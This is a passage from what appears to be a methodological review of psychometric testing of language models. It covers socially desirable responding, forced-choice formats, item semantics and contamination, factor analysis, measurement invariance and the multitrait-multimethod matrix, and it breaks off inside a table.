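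Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognising the test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey over 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once, even when it saw only one item. A larger batch also gives the model more text to be consistent with, but that cannot explain the single-item result. When every item was reverse-keyed, the shift shrank to 0.54 standard deviations, so acquiescence may explain part of it, but not all.

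The same models had alphas above 0.8 on each trait and above 0.93 over all the items together. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because with 100 items, an average correlation of only 0.12 between them gives an alpha of 0.93. A single trait is also unlikely to explain this consistency, since the items cover five supposedly distinct traits.

A flattering shift raises alpha only if some respondents shift more than others, since a shift they all share cancels out. Some evidence suggests that models differ in this way. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, calculated one score per questionnaire, and looked for the single dimension that explained the most variance between models. It explained 47.1 per cent, although the questionnaires covered topics as different as empathy,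 mindfulness and the need for certainty.

To find out what the dimension was, the researchers had three psychology interns rate 289 of the items without seeing the models' answers. Models at one end were more willing to endorse statements about inner experience, and less inclined to give socially desirable answers, than models at the other. The link with desirability was the stronger of the two. Together, the six properties that the interns rated explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how closely the items followed the dimension. The interns did not rate the direction of keying, so the bias that Meyer and colleagues describe could account for some of the rest. The 47.1 per cent may also overstate how much the ordinary scores have in common, because the researchers weighted the items in each questionnaire by what the models' own answers shared.

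Forced choice is the usual remedy. The respondent picks the more accurate of two statements that sound equally good, so there is no flattering answer to choose. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) paired 60 statements about different traits so that the two in a pair never differed by more than 0.18 points on a 9-point desirability scale. Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. Each persona answered twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

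The instruction to impress significantly changed the scores in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but in only four with forced choice. However, forced-choice scores matched the personas' intended profiles less closely, with most correlations still at 0.50 or above. The shorter test may explain some of this difference, since 30 comparisons contain less information than 60 ratings.

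Forced choice also needs a different scoring method. If each comparison gives points to one trait at the expense of another, every respondent gets the same total. Nobody can then be high on all five traits, and if the five scores vary equally, they must correlate -0.25 on average, whoever the respondents are. Okada and colleagues avoided this constraint with item response theory, which estimates a respondent's position on a trait from the probability of each answer. Their model assumes that each statement's appeal depends on the respondent's traits, and that the answer depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements. This puts all respondents on a common scale.

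The experiment shows how far a model's answers can flatter a persona when the model is told to impress, and that forced choice limits this. It does not measure how much a model's answers flatter the model itself by default. Measuring that would require comparing the two formats without a persona or an instruction to impress, and there would be no known profile to check the answers against.

### Items with similar meanings, and questionnaires in the training data

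"Is talkative" and "Is outgoing, sociable" mean nearly the same, so anyone who understands English and avoids contradicting themselves will answer them similarly. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) used software to calculate how similar in meaning the items of several workplace surveys were, without looking at anyone's answers. Those similarities explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in the patterns of employees' responses. The idea that item meanings largely determine how answers correlate is now called the semantic theory of survey response. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* stresses that the theory predicts correlations, not whether scores are high or low.

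A language model has learned which descriptions tend to go together. If a persona prompt describes a shy person, the model can infer that this person is quiet and avoids parties, and it answers all the related items in that direction. A prompt that describes a performer shifts the answers the other way. This knowledge of language is enough to produce strong correlations between items and a high alpha across 50 personas. It can also produce the expected correlations between scales, such as that between agreeableness and low aggression. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) notes that in human data, too, correlations that researchers take as evidence of validity may partly come from the wording.

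Newer software represents the meaning of each item as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings reproduced the structure of a values questionnaire about as well as human answers did. According to *semanticfa* (2026), other researchers found the same factors in the text of a clinical scale as in people's answers to it. Researchers can therefore predict the correlations from the text alone, as a baseline, and check whether a model's answers contain anything more. If they don't, the questionnaire has revealed nothing about the model beyond its understanding of the items.

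Overlap in meaning is not always a flaw, though, because items for one construct ought to be related in meaning. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) points out that text similarity reflects both the content of the construct and mere similarity of wording, and that it cannot replace respondents' answers. A model with a real trait would produce much the same correlations as one that only understands the words, so we cannot use the correlations to tell the two apart.

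Models may also have been trained on the questionnaires. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four popular inventories, including the BFI.

| Task for the model | Average over 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the real text) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
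| Name the trait an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing on the BFI |
| Give the score for each answer option (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a 5-point scale |
| Answer so as to get a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a 5-point scale |

The models recognised what the items measure almost perfectly, and the better ones could also produce whatever score the researchers asked for. The evidence that they had memorised the text is much weaker, since on average their attempts to reproduce an item were no closer to it than a general description of the trait. A model can also name the trait without having seen the questionnaire, because "Tends to be lazy" obviously has something to do with conscientiousness. This hardly matters for reliability, because a model that knows which items belong together can answer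 them consistently, whether it learned this from the scoring key or worked it out from the words.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, looked at whether models answer more consistently when they recognise what an item measures. On a 40-item questionnaire about values, models correctly named the value that an item measures 89 per cent of the time. They did worst on tradition, at 55 per cent, and their answers to the tradition items were also the least consistent. Stimulation did not fit the pattern. In a shorter version of the questionnaire, the models recognised both stimulation items every time, yet their answers to the two were negatively related, perhaps because one of them mentions taking risks. When the researchers rewrote items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent.

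That result fits the idea that models answer consistently because they recognise the construct. But rewriting may also have made the items worse measures of it, in which case people's answers would become less consistent too. Giving the same rewritten items to people would distinguish between the two explanations.

Different changes to the items test for different things:

| New version of the items | What stays the same | What a loss of consistency would suggest |
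|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | The meaning | The model relied on memorised text or on particular words |
| Items rewritten to hide their purpose | The intended construct | The model relied on recognising the construct, or the new items are poor |
| New items about concrete situations, with little shared vocabulary | The intended construct | The model relied on similar meanings |

Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the items and found about the same shift toward flattering answers as with the original wording, so memorised text is not a good explanation for the shift. Paraphrases preserve meaning, so they cannot rule out overlap in meaning between items. Items that describe new situations test for that better, provided the researcher first confirms with human respondents that the items measure the intended construct.

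### Changing the wording, the order and the conversation

A trait should stay stable under changes unrelated to it. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this with more than two million answers in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). They used the BFI and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models answered the items one at a time within a single conversation, in 250 random orders, and the researchers also wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. Most of the comparisons cover 23 open models, only four of which have more than 50 billion parameters. The researchers set the temperature to zero except when they tested reasoning.

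Changing the order alone changed the answers. Larger models varied less, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the 5-point scale. The other changes had mixed effects:

- Paraphrasing increased the variation further in the four largest models, but not significantly in the 19 smaller ones.
- Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the small models less consistent and the four large ones more consistent.
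- Letting models reason before answering increased the variation, even though it generally made them more certain of each individual answer.
- Rewriting the items to suit a language model, for instance by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference.

The last result is evidence that the instability does not come from items that only make sense for people, but it is not conclusive because nobody has validated the adapted items.

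Whether 0.3 is large depends on what the researcher wants to compare. An item that gets a 4 in nine runs out of ten and a 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the changes are independent from item to item, the average of eight such items has a standard deviation of about 0.11. People's trait scores have standard deviations of roughly 0.55 to 0.8, judging by the conversions in Salecha and colleagues. An error of 0.11 would therefore hardly affect a comparison between people. But models are more alike. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the same error would reduce reliability to about 0.47. Reliability would fall further if a new order moved all the items on a scale in the same direction.

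Tosato and colleagues go beyond their data when they conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. They measured only questionnaire answers and did not compare the variation caused by reordering with the differences between models, as a reliability coefficient would. Their results do show that it is unsafe to rely on a score from a single question order and wording. The greater consistency of large models may reflect their more extreme answers, since an answer already at 5 has less room to vary.

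### MindShift and the MMPI's checks on careless answers

The most favourable results come from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which has 567 true-or-false statements. Some of its scales measure problems such as anxiety or cynicism, and others detect unreliable answers. The True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) detects people who say "true" or "false" regardless of content, for example by agreeing with two statements that contradict each other. The Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) detects people who answer related statements inconsistently, as someone would if they had stopped reading them.

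Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (*MindShift*, 2025) gave the MMPI to language models with 100 everyday personas. For each of 15 scales, they then added sentences that expressed the opposite of a problem, a weak form of it or a strong form. In large instruction-tuned models, the strong descriptions moved scores in the expected direction 98 to 100 per cent of the time. For most models, alpha was around 0.8, about the same as for people.

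The checks seem to have worked as well. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" to 96 per cent of the statements, and the researchers excluded it for its TRIN score. Models with VRIN scores above 80, the usual cut-off for people, gave untrustworthy results, and alphas began to fall once VRIN scores passed 60. The models that passed were therefore neither answering at random nor agreeing with nearly everything. The researchers also put each statement in a separate conversation, so the models could not look back at earlier answers to stay consistent. These precautions make their alphas more credible than those from a one-directional scale without checks.

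The alphas still reflect how the models portray personas. The researchers report a separate alpha for each scale in each model, so the rows of data behind it were apparently personas. If so, the variance came largely from the persona descriptions. A model playing a persona that sees no prospects for itself will agree with many statements about hopelessness, because the description and the statements have similar meanings. VRIN cannot detect this, because a model whose answers follow how the statements relate to each other will have a low VRIN score. TRIN is also limited. It catches a model that answers "true" 96 per cent of the time but may miss one with only a moderate bias towards "true".

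It is also unclear what a VRIN score of 80 means for a model. On the MMPI, 50 is the average of a reference group, and 10 points are one standard deviation. Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated their scores with language models as the reference group, because models' averages differ too much from people's. If they did the same for VRIN, a score of 80 is three standard deviations above the average model, and a model could pass while being far less consistent than most people.

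The researchers conclude that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. Their results support a narrower claim, that many models can play a described person coherently across hundreds of statements. To draw conclusions about the models' own traits, they would need to calculate alpha across models without personas and check whether the statements that count when marked "true" rank the models the same way as those that count when marked "false".

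## Testing the factor structure and comparing it with people's

A high alpha shows that the items on a scale rise and fall together, but it doesn't show how many attributes lie behind them. If the extraversion items and the agreeableness items each have an alpha of 0.9, the two scales may measure two traits or a single attribute. Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) can help distinguish these cases. The researcher states in advance which items reflect which construct, calculates the covariances between items that this structure implies, and compares them with the data. The same method can test whether a questionnaire works the same way for language models as for people.

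### From factors to predicted covariances

CFA describes a respondent's answers with the equation

*x* = Λ*η* + *ε*.

Here *x* is the list of a respondent's answers, each measured as a difference from the item's average, and *η* is the respondent's positions on the factors, the unobserved variables that stand for the constructs. The errors *ε* are the parts of the answers that no factor explains. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. Exploratory factor analysis estimates the whole table from the data. In a CFA, the researcher first sets most of the table to zero. For example, "Is talkative" has a loading on extraversion and zeros for the other four traits, so agreeableness can be related to this item only by being correlated with extraversion.

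The equation implies that the covariances between the items are

Σ = ΛΨΛ′ + Θ,

where Ψ contains the variances and covariances of the factors, Θ contains the error variances, and Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. If all variables are standardised, two items that load 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor should correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they load on two factors that correlate 0.3, they should correlate only 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.17. The software looks for the loadings, factor correlations and error variances that bring these predictions as close as possible to the observed covariances.

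Fitting a factor model tests it only if the data contain more variances and covariances than the software has parameters to estimate. Six items have 21 (6 variances and 15 covariances). A one-factor model with the factor's variance fixed at 1 has 12 parameters (six loadings and six error variances). The difference, 9, is the degrees of freedom, which is the number of ways the data could contradict the model. With three items, there are six variances and covariances and six parameters, so one factor will usually fit perfectly, and the fit is not evidence for the model. The 44 items of the BFI have 990 variances and covariances. A model with five correlated factors has 98 parameters, which leaves 892 degrees of freedom.

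### Fit indices

The basic measure of mismatch is the chi-squared statistic, χ². It grows with the size of the sample as well as with the mismatch, so in a large sample even a trivial discrepancy is statistically significant. Researchers therefore also report fit indices, most often these:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the factor model with a baseline that assumes no two items correlate. It is 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀), where df stands for degrees of freedom and the zeros mark the baseline. A CFI of 0.95 means that the factor model removes 95 per cent of the baseline's misfit.
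- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, √((χ² − df) / (df × (*N* − 1))), where *N* is the number of respondents. A chi-squared of 180 with 80 degrees of freedom and 251 respondents gives 0.07.
- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical difference between an observed correlation and the predicted one.

The usual cutoffs, from the statisticians Hu and Bentler, are a CFI of at least 0.95, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and an SRMR of at most 0.08. Many researchers accept a CFI as low as 0.90 and an RMSEA as high as 0.08.

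Weakly loading items can still produce good values on some fit indices. Suppose six items each load only 0.2 on their factor, so that they all correlate 0.04. A model that predicted no correlations would have an SRMR of about 0.03 and pass easily. Its CFI would be zero, because the CFI measures improvement over that same model. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) encountered this "reliability paradox" in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, where GPT-3.5 answered the BFI as 1,000 people described mainly by their demographics. The RMSEA was 0.06, the same as in human data, although most of the loadings were below 0.5. The incremental fit index (IFI), which is closely related to the CFI, was much worse than in people. Judging fit without looking at the loadings is therefore unsafe.

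### Measurement invariance

Comparing a model's agreeableness score with the average person's makes sense only if the questionnaire items relate to agreeableness in the same way for models and people. This condition is called measurement invariance. Under William Meredith's 1993 definition, it holds if the probability that a respondent gives each answer depends only on their level of the trait, not on which group they belong to.

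To compare an AI model's factor structure with people's, researchers add an intercept for each item, which is the expected answer from a respondent whose position on the factor is zero. They then fit the factor model to the AI and human answers at once, requiring more and more of its parameters to be equal across the two groups.

| Level | What is equal in both groups | What the researcher may then compare |
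|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Variances of the factors and their relations to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average positions on the factors |
| Residual | The error variances as well | Averages and other statistics of the raw scale scores |

Researchers commonly accept a level of invariance if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 from the previous level and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. The factor model also has to fit each group separately before the comparison is worth making.

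Claiming that a language model is more or less extraverted than people requires scalar invariance. Suppose a person and a model are equally extraverted, but the model habitually picks answers half a point higher. The loadings can be identical, but the intercepts will differ, and anyone who compares the average scores will mistake the habit for extraversion. If every item is forward-keyed and shifts by the same amount, the test for scalar invariance will also miss the habit, because the shift looks exactly like a real difference in the trait. Adding reverse-keyed items to the questionnaire would reveal it.

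### Too few models for the method

If each row of the data is one language model, CFA usually fails because there are fewer models than items. For example, if 25 models answer the 44 items of the BFI, the 25 deviations from an item's average add up to zero, so the first 24 determine the last. At most 24 items can therefore carry separate information. The deviations on the other 20 are exact weighted sums of the deviations on those 24, whatever the items are about. The covariance matrix then has a rank of at most 24, so its determinant is zero and it can't be inverted.

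The standard method of estimation, maximum likelihood, minimises

ln|Σ| + tr(*S*Σ⁻¹) − ln|*S*| − *p*,

where *S* is the observed covariance matrix, *p* the number of items, and tr the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The determinant |*S*| is zero, and zero has no logarithm, so the statistic that the fit indices depend on does not exist.

Running each model many times does not make up for having too few models. Fifteen runs of 25 models give 375 rows, which is enough to invert the matrix. But the extra rows only show how each model varies from run to run, and the differences between models still have a rank of at most 24. Guidelines for human samples often recommend ten respondents per item or at least 300 in total. For the 44-item BFI, ten per item would mean 440 models, ideally independent ones.

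Exploratory methods are less demanding. Plisiecki and colleagues used exploratory factor analysis only for questionnaires with more complete response profiles than items, and otherwise switched to principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises the variance without having to invert the matrix. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), whose new questionnaire had fit poorly in a CFA, averaged each model's 15 runs and looked for factors in the resulting table of 25 models by 240 items. It then compared those factors with the ones from the main analysis using Tucker's congruence coefficient. For two lists of loadings *a* and *b* this is

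φ = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²),

which equals 1 if the two lists are proportional. Every factor reached at least 0.990. The structure was more fragile when the analysis left out one developer at a time. In 13 of 17 cases every factor stayed at 0.90 or above, but without OpenAI's four models the factor for verbosity fell to 0.611.

High congruence can also arise by chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer workplace surveys as simulated employees, then compared how closely their factors matched human ones with how closely random permutations did. For a work performance questionnaire, congruence averaged 0.828, compared with 0.365 for the permutations, which is convincing. For an engagement questionnaire, ten of the models did no better than chance, including one with a coefficient of 0.856. A coefficient above 0.8 therefore means little without an estimate of the congruence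 expected by chance.

### Studies that did not find the human structure

Researchers can avoid the shortage of models by using personas or repeated runs as rows. Three early studies did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them also tested Meta's Llama 2:

- Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used the BFI-2, a revision of the BFI with 60 items.
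- Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, used the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, including honesty-humility. They ran each model about 400 times without a persona, at temperatures between 0 and 1, and also tested 365 people in Britain.
- Petrov and colleagues used the BFI and compared the models with 123,828 people from a survey by the BBC.

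| Study | Rows of data | Fit in people | Fit in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas per model | CFI 0.71, on a different Big Five questionnaire | CFI 0.24 to 0.58 |
| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 runs per model | CFI 0.75 | No usable solution |
| Petrov and colleagues | 150 short self-descriptions | IFI 0.75 | IFI 0.65 for GPT-3.5, 0.64 for GPT-4 |
| Petrov and colleagues | 1,000 demographic profiles | IFI 0.75 | IFI 0.57 for GPT-3.5, no solution for GPT-4 |

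In the study by Sühr and colleagues, Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94 when it could see its earlier answers, but the five-factor model had a CFI of only 0.32. Anyone who reported only the alpha would have called the questionnaire highly reliable. A PCA was consistent with the CFA. In people, the items for each trait load cleanly on one component, but this pattern did not appear in any of the three language models. Only GPT-4's answers showed any separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and that separation was limited.

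GPT-4 came close to people in a simpler test, which fitted one factor to each trait separately. Its CFI was 0.78, against 0.79 for people. Splitting each trait into three facets raised the CFI to 0.90 in people but lowered it to 0.55 in GPT-4. This drop is somewhat suspicious, because a model with three correlated facets includes the one-factor model as a special case and should hardly fit worse. The samples were also small, with 100 rows for 60 items, and both CFI and RMSEA tend to look worse in small samples than in large ones.

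Peereboom and colleagues could not get meaningful CFA results for any of the models they tested. For GPT-3.5, the software estimated correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible. For GPT-4, the estimation did not converge, and GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run. In the exploratory analyses, the first factor of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. We would expect this if the runs differed mainly in the response bias that Meyer and colleagues describe.

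In the same study, average scores alone would have been misleading. On a second questionnaire, about dark personality traits, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people for sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which looks like a finding about safety. But its honesty-humility scores correlated at about +0.4 with all four dark traits, whereas in people these correlations ranged from -0.33 to -0.57. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as the theory predicts, but its answers on the dark traits did not meet the requirements for a factor analysis. Someone who looked only at correlations between scale scores would have missed this and might have declared the questionnaires valid for GPT-4.

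Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in language models, but their data are weak evidence for this. Each row is a run of the same model without a persona, and these runs may hardly differ in any trait. The researchers acknowledge that a model may be more like an individual than a population, but argue that the correlations between traits should still agree with theory. Molenaar's argument about individuals and groups gives little reason to expect this. The personas in the other two studies are a fairer test, because the rows at least represent different characters. Even there, some of the failure may come from the persona descriptions. A line like "I practice yoga daily" is little guide to how much someone worries, and neuroticism was GPT-4's weakest factor when the personas were short self-descriptions of this kind.

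None of these studies compared many models with one another, but Zierahn and colleagues compared 244 models from 49 families. They first rated how well the items of five Big Five inventories suited language models. The original human items did not reach a sufficient standard, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best inventory to all the models. The five-factor structure did not appear; four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more.

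This is the most relevant evidence against reading Big Five scores as traits on which models differ, because each row of the data is a model. Odd wording probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers chose the inventory for its fit to models. A more likely explanation is that models tend to give answers that make them look good. Zierahn and colleagues found that further training shifted models' scores towards socially desirable traits, and if some models received more of this training than others, several traits would shift together. Because differences between models account for only 3 per cent of the total variance, even a weak shared tendency could dominate the factors. But models could still differ in something that a Big Five inventory doesn't ask about.

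### Simulated people fit better

The most favourable results come from simulated populations. In December 2025, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, asked GPT-4o mini to impersonate people in the United Kingdom of a given age and gender and, in three of four studies, ethnicity. Each study had roughly 300 simulated people and as many real ones. Two used existing scales. For the other two, the researchers first built a new scale from simulated answers and only then collected answers from people. The CFI for real and simulated people together fell as follows when the researchers required more to be equal:

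| Scale | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change (15 items) | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Confidence with digital technology (25 items) | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.819 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI (9 items, new) | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.000 |
| Anxiety about AI (13 items, new) | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.390 |

The climate scale failed at the configural level, and the technology scale passed only that level cleanly. Both new scales held up through the scalar level, although the first slightly exceeded the usual limit there. These two results are impressive because the simulated answers predicted the structure of people's answers before anyone had collected them. When analysed alone, the human answers fitted the simulated structure with CFIs of 0.963 and 0.943.

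The researchers also compared simulated men with simulated women. On the technology scale, the CFI was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 at the metric level and 0.932 at the scalar level. The loadings were therefore equal, but support for equal intercepts is limited because the drop from the metric to the scalar level is twice what the usual rule allows. On the two new scales, invariance held at every level. Equality here is less impressive than it would be between real men and women, because one language model produced both halves of the data from prompts that differed only in a person's demographics, and there was little reason to expect its interpretation of the items to differ between the two groups.

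These CFIs are not comparable with those for the Big Five, since these scales are shorter and narrower. In all four studies, the variances and distributions of the simulated scores also differed from those of real people. On the technology scale, the researchers could match each simulated person with a real one of the same age and gender, and the correlations between their scores were between 0.19 and 0.35. All six simulated subscales, from communicating to creating content, correlated most strongly with the real subscale for solving problems. The simulated scores apparently reflected how general technical confidence varies with age and gender, and hardly anything about the separate skills.

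Other recent simulations also gave mixed results. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) built personas from data about real people and checked whether their BFI items grouped as they do in those people. When the personas included only demographics, the items grouped as expected for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers had to remove one openness item for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the openness scale and all four reverse-keyed agreeableness items for Qwen 3.5 Plus. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that related subscales were too hard to tell apart. The usual check divides the average correlation between items from two different subscales by the average correlation between items within each subscale, and a ratio above 0.85 suggests that the two subscales measure the same thing. The ratio exceeded 0.85 for 67 per cent of the pairs in simulated employees and 33 per cent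 in people.

So newer models seem to be getting better at reproducing human structure through personas, at least for some questionnaires. This is evidence about how well they simulate people. If a novelist who understands people well filled out the BFI for 300 invented characters, a factor analysis would recover the Big Five but show nothing about the novelist's own personality. The same is true of a language model that answers as 300 people. If the semantic theory of survey response is right, the model may need even less insight into people than the novelist does. In the study by Cipriani and colleagues, the model also answered the whole questionnaire in each reply, so it could keep later answers consistent with earlier ones.

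Cipriani and colleagues concede that treating draws from one model as different individuals may be a category error. They recommend using such data to try out a new scale before testing it on people, not to replace human respondents.

### Rival explanations of good and bad fit

Even a perfect fit does not show what a factor measures. If ten forward-keyed items all correlate 0.5 only because some models favour high numbers more than others, a single factor with loadings of 0.71 reproduces the correlations exactly, and the CFI is 1. The factor measures only this bias, but the fit would be the same if the researcher labelled the factor extraversion.

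Some competing theories also predict identical covariances, so collecting more responses to the same scales cannot decide between them. For example, three scales might measure three distinct but correlated traits, or they might all reflect one broader factor, perhaps a wish to make a good impression. The first theory requires estimating three correlations and the second requires estimating three loadings on the broader factor, and the two fit equally well. A researcher can tell them apart only with other kinds of data, such as scores on a measure that the traits and the wish to impress should affect in opposite directions.

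A bad fit has several possible causes too. The respondents may hardly differ in the trait, the sample may be too small, or a response bias may have separated the reverse-keyed items from the rest. If the researcher can exclude these, the bad fit is evidence against the human scoring key (the list of which items belong to which trait), but it does not show that the answers lack structure. Sühr and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of the BFI-2, writing that models may have something that deserves to be called personality, but that nobody yet knows whether it resembles human personality.

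Some evidence points to structure that the human key does not capture. The single dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires correlated above 0.5 with 32 of them, and it places GPT-5.4 Pro far from the ordinary GPT-5.4. Response styles may account for part of this dimension, but it is a consistent difference between models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) altered Nemotron 3 Super and two versions of Qwen3.5-9B in 73 to 89 ways each, using system prompts, examples in the prompt and further training, and measured a set of traits in every version. An exploratory analysis found three factors, which matched across the three models with congruence coefficients of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the top 5 per cent of random data. The factors describe which traits change together when someone modifies a model, and models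 from different developers may differ in other ways. The factor names only summarise the traits with the highest loadings, so this study does not identify the underlying constructs either.

### Writing new tests for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that researchers should stop using human questionnaires to test AI models. They compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died. They argue that psychologists calibrate a test for one population, and that its scores lose their meaning when the factor loadings change.

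Their example is the BFI-2 item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a human sample it loads 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explains 36 per cent of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, it loaded 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6 per cent, and it loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism. Another 18 of the 60 items had no variance. The example has the same weakness as the study by Peereboom and colleagues, because its rows are runs of a single model. The researchers concede that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

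Their argument about risk does not depend on that choice. A good theory makes predictions that would probably fail if the theory were false. The prediction that a model's Big Five averages will look human could easily succeed even if the theory were false. In one reference sample, people's averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on the 5-point scale. A program that always answers 3 would land in that range for some traits, as would one that always answers 4 on a scale with balanced keying. A specific pattern of loadings is much harder to produce by accident.

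Zierahn and colleagues chose an inventory for its suitability to models, yet the human factor structure still did not hold. This strengthens the case for new constructs as well as new wording. Sühr and colleagues propose starting from behaviours known to differ between language models. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models, and some traits that matter for models may have no human counterpart.

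The main objection to this standard is that it would also disqualify questionnaires for people. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that good fit and invariance are hard to achieve even in human data, especially across cultures, and calls CFA on model answers "both trivial and irrelevant" as a measure of what a model can do. Fit was indeed poor in the human results above, where the CFIs of 0.71 and 0.75 and the IFI of 0.75 are all well below 0.90, yet few psychologists would conclude that people have no personality. The usual explanation is that CFA is too strict for broad traits. It requires every item to have a loading of exactly zero on all traits but its own, whereas "Is outgoing, sociable" probably has a little to do with agreeableness too. Exploratory structural equation modelling allows such small loadings and typically fits personality data better. Serapio-García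 and colleagues also chose not to rely on factor analysis as evidence of validity.

This is a good argument against judging language models only by a cutoff of 0.95, but a weaker one against comparing them with people on the same items. In the early studies, the expected factor structure fitted language models' answers worse than people's, and the misfit was of a different kind. In human data, items mostly load on the intended factor, with small loadings on others. In the language models' data, reverse-keyed items formed their own factor, or four traits merged into one. Allowing small additional loadings would not fix either problem. A fair comparison would give people and language models the same questionnaire, use samples of equal size, and fit the same factor model to both, allowing small loadings on other traits.

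New tests would face the same shortage of respondents. Sühr and colleagues admit that nobody has defined the population of language models or what a representative sample of it would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many of them were derived from a few pretrained models. They add that researchers cannot assume invariance between language models either, because developers train them on different data. A questionnaire calibrated on this year's models may therefore need recalibrating for the next generation.

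## Building the multitrait-multimethod matrix

A factor analysis of one questionnaire can't show whether a factor is a trait or a habit that affects every answer. To find out, a researcher has to measure the trait by another method as well and see whether the results agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out how to do this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*.

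The multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix is based on the idea that every test is a "trait-method unit". Its scores depend on both the trait and the way of measuring it, and the same method could also affect scores for a quite different trait. For example, the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63. He found this unreasonable and suspected a halo effect, in which the rater's general impression of a person influences every rating. But with a single method, nobody can rule out that intelligent teachers really have better voices. Separating the two explanations takes at least two traits and at least two methods. The matrix is a table of the correlations between all the resulting trait-method units. It remains highly cited, according to Marsh and colleagues, and statisticians have since developed models that estimate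 trait and method variance from it.

### A worked example

Campbell and Fiske explain the matrix with invented data on three traits (A, B and C) and three methods (1, 2 and 3). A1 stands for trait A measured by method 1.

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | | | | |
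| A2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | | | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | | | | |
| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) | | | |
| A3 | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.11 | **0.67** | 0.42 | 0.33 | (0.94) | | |
| B3 | 0.23 | **0.58** | 0.12 | 0.43 | **0.66** | 0.34 | 0.67 | (0.92) | |
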